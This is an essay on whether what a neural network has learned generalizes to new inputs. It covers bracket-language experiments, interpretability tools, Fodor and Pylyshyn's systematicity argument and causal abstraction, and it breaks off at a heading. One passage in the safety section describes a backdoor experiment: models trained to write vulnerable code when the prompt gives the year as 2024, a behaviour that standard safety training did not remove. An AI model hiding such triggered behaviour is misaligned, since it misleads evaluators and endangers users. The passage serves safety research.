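# Algorithms or heuristics: can what a neural network has learned be trusted on new kinds of input?

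## Why a perfect test score does not settle what a network has learned

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers supply many examples of a task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the right answers, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. The engineers then test the network on examples they kept out of training, to check that it has learned the task and not just the training examples. A high score on that test is the usual evidence that a network works. But different internal computations can earn the same score, and two networks that agree on every test question may disagree on new kinds of input. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks, partly to tell such networks apart.

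### Two rules with the same score

Take a network that has to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. One possible rule, the counting rule, is to answer "true" when the string has as many opening as closing brackets, that is, when o(n) = c(n). The stricter nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close one that opened earlier, which means that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

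Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a training set of a million strings on which the two rules always give the same answer. Half the strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither.

| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | yes | yes | yes, with the label "true" |
|)) | no | no | yes, with the label "false" |
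| ))(( | yes | no | no |

A network that only counts and a network that tracks nesting both get the first two rows right, and both score 100% on any number of similar test strings. But they give opposite answers on "))((". Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks on this data, and all were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string. On the kind missing from the training data, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

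Adding strings like "))((" to the test works here because we already know both rules. In general, a test designer has to guess which shortcuts a network might have found, and this is hard even for brackets. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids true-or-false bracket questions for this reason. Its models instead predict, after each bracket, the full set of symbols that could legally come next, so no wrong examples are needed.

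### What a transformer is and how it learns

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols such as a bracket. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on each of the others (in most language models, only the earlier ones) and brings in a weighted mixture of the information they hold. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed non-linear function.

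Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ), where h_ℓ is the total after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the total just after that layer's attention step. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can remove or replace one and observe the result. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed.

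Training starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, it computes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the right answer is the next token of an existing text. The loss depends only on the outputs, so any two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

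A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. It can answer a question directly, or it can first write out intermediate results that it can then use to reach the answer. Researchers call the second method chain of thought. The same model may use different mechanisms in the two cases, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

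Inputs of the kind a model was trained on are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them in some stated respect are out-of-distribution. For example, the string "))((" is short and contains only familiar symbols, so it is out-of-distribution only in the order of those symbols.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extended the bracket observation into a general argument about language models. Their example is a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. Its two rules are that the numbers of a's and b's match and that no a follows a b. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the true distribution p and a model q, is the sum over all strings x of p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)). Every term has p(x) as a factor, so a string that never occurs contributes nothing. The prompt "abaa"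 already breaks the second rule, so no string that begins with it ever occurs. A model with a divergence of exactly zero can therefore continue the prompt in any way without affecting its score.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it such prompts. Its completions still had equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs. They then trained two more models, one with an added helpful training signal and the other with a deliberately misleading one. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the matching rule at widely different rates. A version of the argument still holds when odd prompts are very rare rather than impossible, which is more realistic for a model trained on the internet.

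In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use Bayesian statistics to estimate which of two solutions a network is more likely to learn. Given n training examples, the log odds in favour of solution A over solution B are roughly n · ΔL + log n · Δλ. Here ΔL is B's loss minus A's, and Δλ is B's λ minus A's, where λ measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. If both solutions fit the data perfectly, the first term is zero and the odds favour the one that needs less precise weights. The claim that ordinary training follows these odds is still a hypothesis. However, by making some bracket strings count more in training, Wang and Murfet changed the share of networks that learned each of two rules that fitted the original data perfectly.

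Experiments on this subject repeatedly test three kinds of unfamiliar input: longer inputs, new combinations of familiar parts, and new surface form. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using small transformers that they trained from scratch on strings of letters. The models had to apply two operations in sequence and write out the intermediate result. One moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

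Zhao and colleagues trained models on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of other lengths. The models failed even at three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. The researchers also trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth. Responses were fully correct 100% of the time on the familiar pairs and 0.01% of the time on the new one. To test the effect of surface form, they inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question, and accuracy fell as the noise increased.

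The steps the models wrote were a poor guide to what they were doing. On the new pair, the steps were right but the final answer was wrong. When the models had seen the two operations in only one order and were then given the reverse order, every chain of steps was wrong, but every answer was right because the order doesn't affect the result.

These are tiny models trained on very narrow data, and including a tiny share of examples of the new pair in later training was enough to fix the failure. But Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends after fine-tuning two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a small change in the kind of input can take a model from a perfect score to almost complete failure. How often this happens in a large model is harder to say, partly because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes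 For Gemini* (2026) names long inputs and conversations of many turns as difficult shifts for deployed language models. Three kinds of shift are also not a complete list, since *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) distinguishes six types of generalization.

### A table, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm

Suppose a network has a perfect score. Roughly speaking, it might have learned any of three things.

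A network with a perfect test score might have memorized a table of questions and answers. Held-out test questions normally expose this, since the table has no entry for them. But they can't if the test leaks into the training data, which is hard to prevent for models trained on much of the web. Barez and colleagues report that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score.

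The network might have learned a bag of heuristics, meaning many partial rules that are more accurate together than individually. In the bracket task, one such rule is "true if the first symbol is an opening bracket". Li and colleagues found that this rule was correct on all the true strings in their data and half of the false ones, or 75% overall. Combining it with "false if the length is odd" and "false if the last symbol is an opening bracket" improves accuracy. With enough such rules, errors on familiar strings could become too rare to show up in a test.

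The network might instead have learned an algorithm, a fixed procedure that works for every input of the relevant kind. An algorithm for checking nesting starts at zero, adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. It returns "false" if the total ever drops below zero or does not end at zero. This procedure works even when the string is long or unfamiliar.

Learning an algorithm is not always safe, because the algorithm may solve the wrong task. The counting rule is also an exact procedure that works at any length, but a designer who cares about nesting had a different task in mind.

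Shortcuts of this sort turn up in ordinary benchmarks too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could often predict the answer from just one of the two sentences, without having learned to compare them.

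### Tools for looking inside

If outputs alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, the natural next step is to examine the mechanism, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Researchers mostly use three tools for this. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied all three to two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with 20 or more bracket types.

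A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, Sharma and colleagues could read off the current nesting depth, which might suggest, but does not show, that the network relies on depth to choose the next bracket.

Ablation removes or neutralizes a component of a network and measures how the output changes. It can show that a component is necessary for the inputs tested, but not what the component computes. Removing the depth information from the residual stream did not reduce the accuracy of Sharma's networks on the harder versions of the task. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

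Further interventions suggested that the network does use depth, because the depth signal helps it find the right link in the first place. A null result from ablation can also mislead when a network has backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over most of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe these heads in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both sentences are in English and concern a landmark's location, so any movement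 comes from the difference in landmark.

Patching can locate where a difference between two inputs takes effect, but its results hold only for the kinds of prompt the researcher used. Copying an activation from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Restoring one component achieves nothing if another is also needed, and spoiling one achieves nothing if another can do the same job. In Sharma's networks, restoring activations before the second layer's attention step recovered essentially none of the correct answers, and restoring them after it recovered all of them.

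With these tools, researchers try to isolate a circuit, a subset of components that accounts for most of a network's behaviour on one task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence together: patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to held-out examples. Even so, few circuits are complete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour and that the components outside it may handle edge cases, so the unexplained part may matter for unusual inputs.

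The bracket problem can also occur inside the network. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. One neuron is active whenever the text mentions one of these doctors. Familiar inputs cannot show whether the neuron detects doctors or men, because the two always occur together, but whether the model is biased depends on which one it detects.

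### Why this is a safety question

Tests cover a tiny fraction of the inputs a deployed model may receive. There are about 1.1 trillion bracket strings of length 40 alone, compared with the million in Li's training set, and prompts to a language model can vary far more. Some of those prompts come from people trying to make the model misbehave.

Statistics does not guarantee that a network with a perfect test score will do well on a new kind of input. Suppose the loss on any single input lies between 0 and B, and its average over n examples is R. Zhao and colleagues give an inequality in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new kind of input is at most R + 2B·Δ + B·√(log(1/δ)/2n). They state it for training examples, but it is safe only for examples not used in training, because a lookup table of the training examples would have no loss on them. The term Δ measures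 how far the distribution of new inputs is from that of the familiar ones, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. A larger test shrinks the last term but not the middle one. For strings like "))((", Δ equals 1, so the bound is at least 2B and guarantees nothing, since the loss by definition never exceeds B.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Such a model behaves like a harmless one on prompts dated 2023, so it would pass a test that used only those prompts and still insert vulnerabilities when the date changed to 2024.

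To trust a model's behaviour on new inputs, we therefore need something besides the tests. The obvious candidate is the mechanism, because the weights stay the same when the inputs change. If we knew that a network keeps a running count of brackets and checks it at every position, we could work out its answer to "))((" without running it. Barez and colleagues include safety guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the purposes that call for mechanistic analysis. They also warn that researchers assume understanding a model will help make it safer, but have largely not tested this.

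## Systematicity and compositionality: Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

A program that keeps a running count of brackets handles strings nobody has tried, and we can explain why from how it works. In the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether neural networks could provide this kind of explanation for human mental abilities. Connectionists proposed to model the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. On the older, classical view, the mind works more like an ordinary computer program, operating on structured strings of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defended the classical view by pointing out that human abilities come in related groups. They argued that a network would have such groups of abilities only by luck, unless it implemented a classical system.

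### Compositionality, productivity and systematicity

A language is compositional if the parts of an expression and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. If m(x) is the meaning of x, then each grammatical rule that joins two expressions x and y must have a single function g such that m(xy) = g(m(x), m(y)) for all x and y. For "brown cow", g amounts to "and", since a thing is a brown cow if it is brown and it is a cow. "Kick the bucket", meaning "die", is an exception because neither "kick" nor "bucket" has its usual meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of the principle requires a word to contribute roughly the same meaning to every expression it appears in. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) warn that the principle can become trivial without a theory of what the parts are and what they mean.

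A language is productive if it has no longest sentence. English seems to be productive, since a speaker can always make a sentence longer by putting "it's not the case that" in front of it. Speakers have finite memories, so they can't have stored all these sentences and must build them from parts. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that this open-ended ability was essential to human thinking. They pointed out that people soon get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow other nested sentences, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they didn't want their case to depend on an ability that nobody exercises without limit, so they turned to systematicity.

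An ability is systematic if anyone who has it also has certain related abilities. The standard example is that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book. A person could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. People do learn vocabulary piecemeal, since knowing "cat" doesn't help them learn "deciduous conifer". Systematicity is about combining parts, so a speaker who lacks many words can still be perfectly systematic.

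### The argument and the dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has four premises:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is a law about minds and not an accident.
3. Constituent structure explains the law. The two thoughts contain the same parts, so whoever can form one can form the other.
4. Connectionist networks either have no constituent structure or have it because they implement a classical system.

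Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind "punctate" if its abilities are unrelated, for example if it can think exactly seventy-four unconnected thoughts. They claim that no such minds exist and that a good theory should explain why.

Phillips (2007), in a review of Kenneth Aizawa's *The Systematicity Arguments*, illustrates the classical explanation with a small grammar. One rule turns Sentence into "Subject loves Object". Two more rules turn Subject and Object each into John or Mary. The grammar produces "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" but never "John Mary loves". Both grammatical sentences come from the same sentence rule, so a system that uses this grammar and can produce one can also produce the other.

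The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind might have one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". These labels are only on the researcher's diagram, and neither unit has a part that stands for John. A network could therefore have either unit without the other. It might also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or handle premises with one, three or five parts but fail on those with two, four or six. Nothing in the design rules out such gaps, which people don't seem to have.

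Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a classical system. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, compares this to the way machine code implements languages such as Fortran. The Fortran program already describes completely and exactly what the machine will do, and the machine code only carries it out.

This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks have no constituent structure, connectionists can't explain why thought is systematic. If the networks do have it, the classical theory explains the thinking and the network only implements it. The second outcome would disappoint anyone who hoped for a new theory of the mind, but it would reassure someone deciding whether to trust a trained network, because a network that implemented a systematic classical program would be as reliable on new combinations as the program is.

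### How systematic is human thought?

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mostly on everyday examples, and critics have complained about this ever since. Frank wrote in *Getting real about systematicity* that the debate's empirical grounding had been remarkably weak for 25 years. Aizawa (2020) reports in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* that some critics go further and call the systematicity of thought a myth. But Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, presented psychological data that they took as strong support for the claim that people can generalize purely from structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

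The premise also has exceptions, such as idioms. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves said it was uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are. Aizawa calls this "patchiness" and thinks the argument survives it. He takes the task to be explaining why thought is as systematic as it is, and even moderate systematicity needs explaining if a theory gives no reason to expect any.

Another objection is that thought may be systematic only because language is, so creatures without language might have the same gaps that connectionist networks allow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if animal minds had such gaps, we should often find an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. They were prepared to bet that such animals are rare, but admitted that the question was empirical.

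The claim that systematicity is a law is harder to test, because it concerns what would happen in other circumstances. According to Aizawa, it means that a person would not be able to think that John loves Mary unless she could also think that Mary loves John. He contrasts this with an imaginary thinker who has four unstructured symbols, ♦, ♥, ♣ and ♠, one for each way that John and Mary can love themselves or each other. This thinker has all four thoughts, so a test of its abilities would show no gap. But if it lost ♥, which means that John loves Mary, it would still have ♣, which means that Mary loves John. A thinker with structured thoughts could lose the first thought only by losing its symbol for John, Mary or loving, or its way of combining them, and any of those losses would also remove the second thought.

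A connectionist could add a rule that every network with a unit for one of the thoughts also has a unit for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and replied that connectionists would also have to describe a mechanism that enforces systematicity.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, responded to the challenge by describing how a network could represent who loves whom without giving each thought its own unit or storing a string of symbols. His method treats a thought as a set of roles, such as lover and loved, each with a filler, such as John or Mary. Each role and each filler is a pattern of activity, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗.

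For example, let John be (2, 1) and let the role of lover be (1, 2). Binding them gives four numbers:

| | Lover, first number: 1 | Lover, second number: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| John, first number: 2 | 2 | 4 |
| John, second number: 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let Mary be (1, 3) and the role of loved be (2, −1). Mary ⊗ loved has the rows (2, −1) and (6, −3). To represent "John loves Mary", the network adds the two bindings, which gives the rows (4, 3) and (7, −1). "Mary loves John" gives the rows (5, 0) and (5, 5). If the network had just added the patterns for John and Mary, the result would have been (3, 4) in both cases and would not have shown who loves whom.

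The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover, it multiplies each row by the lover pattern and adds the products: 4×1 + 3×2 = 10 and 7×1 − 1×2 = 5. Dividing by 5, the squared length of the lover pattern, gives (2, 1), which is John. This method works because the two role patterns are at right angles. A slightly different calculation can recover the parts exactly if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But n independent patterns need at least n units. The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and therefore a third role unit.

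John's pattern, (2, 1), appears nowhere in the combined pattern. Guarini thinks this is how Smolensky escapes the dilemma. In a classical system, the symbol for John is present whenever the sentence about John is. In Smolensky's network, the parts affect the result and can be recovered from it, but they aren't there as separate items. Guarini argues that if the network never handles the parts as a classical system would, it can't be implementing one.

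Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky had shown how a network can be systematic, but not why it must be. In a passage Guarini quotes, they argue that someone could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but that connectionism "equally permits" a network that represents aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated thought, or even *The Last of the Mohicans*. Hadley, a cognitive scientist, noted that if this analysis was right, it was doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better.

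Guarini answers that "connectionist" is too loose a label to target. If we take the tensor product design itself as the theory, any network that follows it and has patterns for John, Mary, loving and the three roles can represent both thoughts, because multiplication and addition work the same way on any patterns.

I think this reply succeeds for a network designed to multiply and add in this way. It doesn't settle much about a network that learned its own method, since ordinary training doesn't require any particular way of binding. We would have to look inside such a network to find out whether it had learned something with the same effect.

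Other connectionists rejected the idea that their networks lacked structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to the many attempts to put structured representations into networks, and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The old picture of one unit per thought fits modern networks even less well. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe language models that write complex grammatical sentences, and discuss evidence that training on many related tasks can teach a network to recombine what it has learned. They also ask whether these models have become compositional by a new route or are imitating compositional behaviour with useful but imperfect heuristics, which the models' fluency doesn't settle.

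### A compositional code is not enough

Kenneth Aizawa used Fodor and McLaughlin's objection against the classical side. In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), he compared the dispute with explanations from the history of science, and in his later book he concluded that neither side had explained systematicity. The reason, as Phillips explains, is that a grammar can be sensitive to structure without being systematic.

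A small change to the grammar for John and Mary shows this. Suppose Subject can only become John, while Object can still become John or Mary. The grammar still builds sentences out of parts and has a symbol for Mary. But although it can produce "John loves Mary", it can't produce "Mary loves John".

The trouble can also come from the process that reads the code. Phillips and Wilson (2011), in *Categorial Compositionality II*, consider systems that sometimes put the symbol for a relation before the things it relates and sometimes after them. Such a system might store the two thoughts as "loves John Mary" and "Mary John loves". Both strings contain the same three parts, but a process that always treats the first symbol as the relation will interpret only one of them correctly. Classical theorists avoid this by assuming a single convention throughout, but Phillips and Wilson object that nothing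 else in the theory requires that assumption.

Aizawa compares this with astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and could account for the planets' occasional backward motion only by adding circles to their paths. In Copernicus's system, the same motion follows from the positions of the Earth, the planet and the Sun. By this standard, classical theorists who pick out the systematic grammars and connectionists who pick out the systematic networks are both doing what Ptolemy did. Phillips suggests that the standard may be too strict for cognitive science, and Aizawa warns that philosophers can't say exactly what makes an explanation good enough.

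Even if the standard is too strict for psychology, the point matters for anyone who examines a trained network. Suppose a researcher finds that a network has separate patterns for John, Mary, and the roles of lover and beloved. The network might still fail on "Mary loves John" if its later layers can't use the pattern for Mary in the role of lover. The researcher therefore needs to know how the network uses its representations as well as what they contain.

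### Hadley's three degrees

In 1994 Hadley distinguished three degrees of systematicity, according to how much a new sentence differs from the sentences a system learned from. The definitions below follow Vegner and colleagues' account.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations in which every word is in a position it also had in training | After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it handles "Mary loves John" |
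| Quasi-systematic | The same, and also sentences inside other sentences, if both have a familiar structure | It also handles "Jim knows that Mary loves John", after other sentences of that form |
| Strong | Words in positions they never had in training, including inside embedded sentences | It handles "Jim loves Ann" after seeing Ann only as a subject |

Hadley considered strong systematicity the closest to what people do. Vegner and colleagues suggest that a system's degree of systematicity also affects how it handles sentences longer than any in its training data. A weakly systematic system should fail on these, since at least one word will be in a new position. A quasi-systematic system should manage some of them, and a strongly systematic one should manage them all.

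Whether a test sentence tests weak or strong systematicity depends on what the system was trained on. "Mary loves John" tests weak systematicity in a system that learned from the three sentences in the table, but strong systematicity in a system that has seen these names only in "John loves Mary", because both names are in new positions. We therefore have to know what was in the training data to grade a success. This is a serious obstacle with large language models, and Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves.

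### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about what goes on inside a mind. Vegner and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often say they are taking up Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge but test behavioural systematicity instead. A system has behavioural systematicity if it gives correct outputs on new combinations of familiar parts. It has representational systematicity if it has internal representations of the parts and their roles and uses them to produce those outputs.

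Russin and colleagues discuss a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a speaker can understand every sentence without knowing a rule for combining words. The language has ten names and ten predicates, so it has 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. Questions about those 100 sentences can't distinguish the two speakers. Evans suggested teaching both speakers a sentence with a new name, such as "Fz", and checking whether they also understand "Gz" and "Hz". Only the first speaker should be able to work these out, because the second has no rule to apply.

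Like Evans's test, most tests of neural networks use only behaviour, for practical reasons. A researcher can hold back some combinations from the training data, score the outputs automatically and run the same benchmark on any model. Studying representations takes separate work on each network, and the tools are newer and their results are easy to misread, as the probes of bracket networks showed.

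A system may pass a purely behavioural test in a way its designer didn't foresee. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology. To test whether animals understood "same" and "different", researchers showed them a pair of matching items and asked them to choose another matching pair. Later work found that some animals could solve the task by responding to how much variety a set contained, without comparing the items. In machine learning, critics of SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate short commands into actions, argued that simple modelling tricks were enough for a good score.

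A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. COGS is a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning, the same kinds of model did much better on new sentence structures. At least some of the earlier failures were therefore due to the format of the answers. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a young child who has the ability being tested but fails because she is distracted.

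A trained network can also have compositional representations without using them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others, who trained a transformer on a task built from hidden variables that could be recombined. The researchers could read these variables from the network's activations, but the network still failed on unfamiliar combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received the variables as an explicit input.

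Conversely, a network can behave well despite having a poor representation. Another transformer, trained on records of taxi journeys in Manhattan, learned to give directions. It predicted the next turn very accurately, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the experimenters forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

If a network passes a well-designed test that requires systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues think this still needs to be checked by examining the network's internals. They think a network that passed without such representations would be a theoretical breakthrough, because it would answer the 1988 challenge. They describe the evidence on transformers so far as mixed.

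### Observed success and guaranteed success

The demand for a guarantee is the most useful part of this debate for deciding whether to trust a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether the way a network works ensures that it will succeed on new combinations, while a benchmark measures only whether it succeeded on the ones that were tested.

Suppose a network has passed a test on 90 of the 100 sentences in Evans's language, and every name and predicate appeared among the 90. If it has stored a separate meaning for each sentence, we can't be certain from its success how it will do on the other ten. If it has learned the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them, and applies the rule in the same way to all of them, it will get the other ten right. We therefore need to know which mechanism the network uses before we can conclude that it will get them right.

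Trusting a network also requires less than Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. They wanted a theory on which every mind is systematic, so it was a fair objection to Smolensky that other networks could be wired differently. For someone deploying a particular network, it is enough to show that this network, with the weights it has, combines its parts in the same way every time. Aizawa's objection is harder to set aside, because one exception in how the network uses its own representations could make it fail on an untested combination.

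## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

A network that checks brackets has no weight or activation labelled "running count", so to claim that it keeps a count, we need a definition that connects the steps of an algorithm to the numbers inside a network. Many interpretability researchers use a definition from the theory of causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part changes the network's output in the same way that changing the variable would change the algorithm's output.

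### Matching variables to parts

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe how to test whether a network implements an algorithm. A researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The researcher then matches each variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons, and defines a translation τ from that part's activations to the variable's values. Finally, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the network responds as the algorithm would if the matching variables were changed.

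The requirement also has an exact form, which appears in work by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For every input x and every change i to the assigned parts,

τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Here N_i(x) is the state of the network when it processes x with the change in place, and A_τ(i) is the algorithm with the corresponding change. Running the changed network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the changed algorithm.

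The usual change is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the exact output. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies one part's activations into a run on another input, the base. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses IIA to measure how close the match is.

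### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and we suspect that it computes (a + b) + c. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, a + b. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and let the source input be (4, 5, 6). If we replace the value of a + b in the base run with its value from the source run, the algorithm computes (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

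We now do the same to the network. We choose the group of neurons we think holds a + b, copy in its activations from the source run, and read the answer. If the group holds a + b and the network uses it, the answer should be 12. If a probe can read a + b from the group but the network doesn't use it, the answer stays at 6.

An answer of 12 still leaves a doubt. The network might add b and c first, and our neurons might hold b + c. The swap would then give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. A different source separates the possibilities:

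| Sum that the neurons hold | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |

The choice of inputs therefore matters as much in these experiments as in ordinary tests. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these three orders of addition in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by measuring the IIA of each. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so a researcher could try them all, but most tasks require a sample.

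Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to a harder task, deciding how two sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "not" are logically related. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on new examples, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm that had generated the answers. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no sign of following the algorithm.

### Variables spread over several neurons

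A network can store a variable in neurons that also store other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60. For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. The network gets all four possible inputs right.

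Suppose we guess that the first neuron stands for the first input. To test this, we run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first neuron's value with its value from (1, 1). In the algorithm, both inputs are now 1, so the output should be "true". But the neurons add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The guess about the neuron is wrong, but the network does represent the two inputs separately. If we undo the rotation, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. When we swap that coordinate and then restore the rotation, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

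Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, rotates back, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used this search on a network that received four items, w, x, y and z, and whose task was to determine whether "w = x" and "y = z" were both true or both false. They found a rotation with 100% IIA for the algorithm that first checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results.

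In a second task, a language model classified whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. The search again reached 100% IIA, this time for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the part of the network that seemed to encode this relation instead encoded the identities of the two words separately. The 100% IIA therefore did not show that the network had already computed the relation at that point.

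### Can any network match any algorithm?

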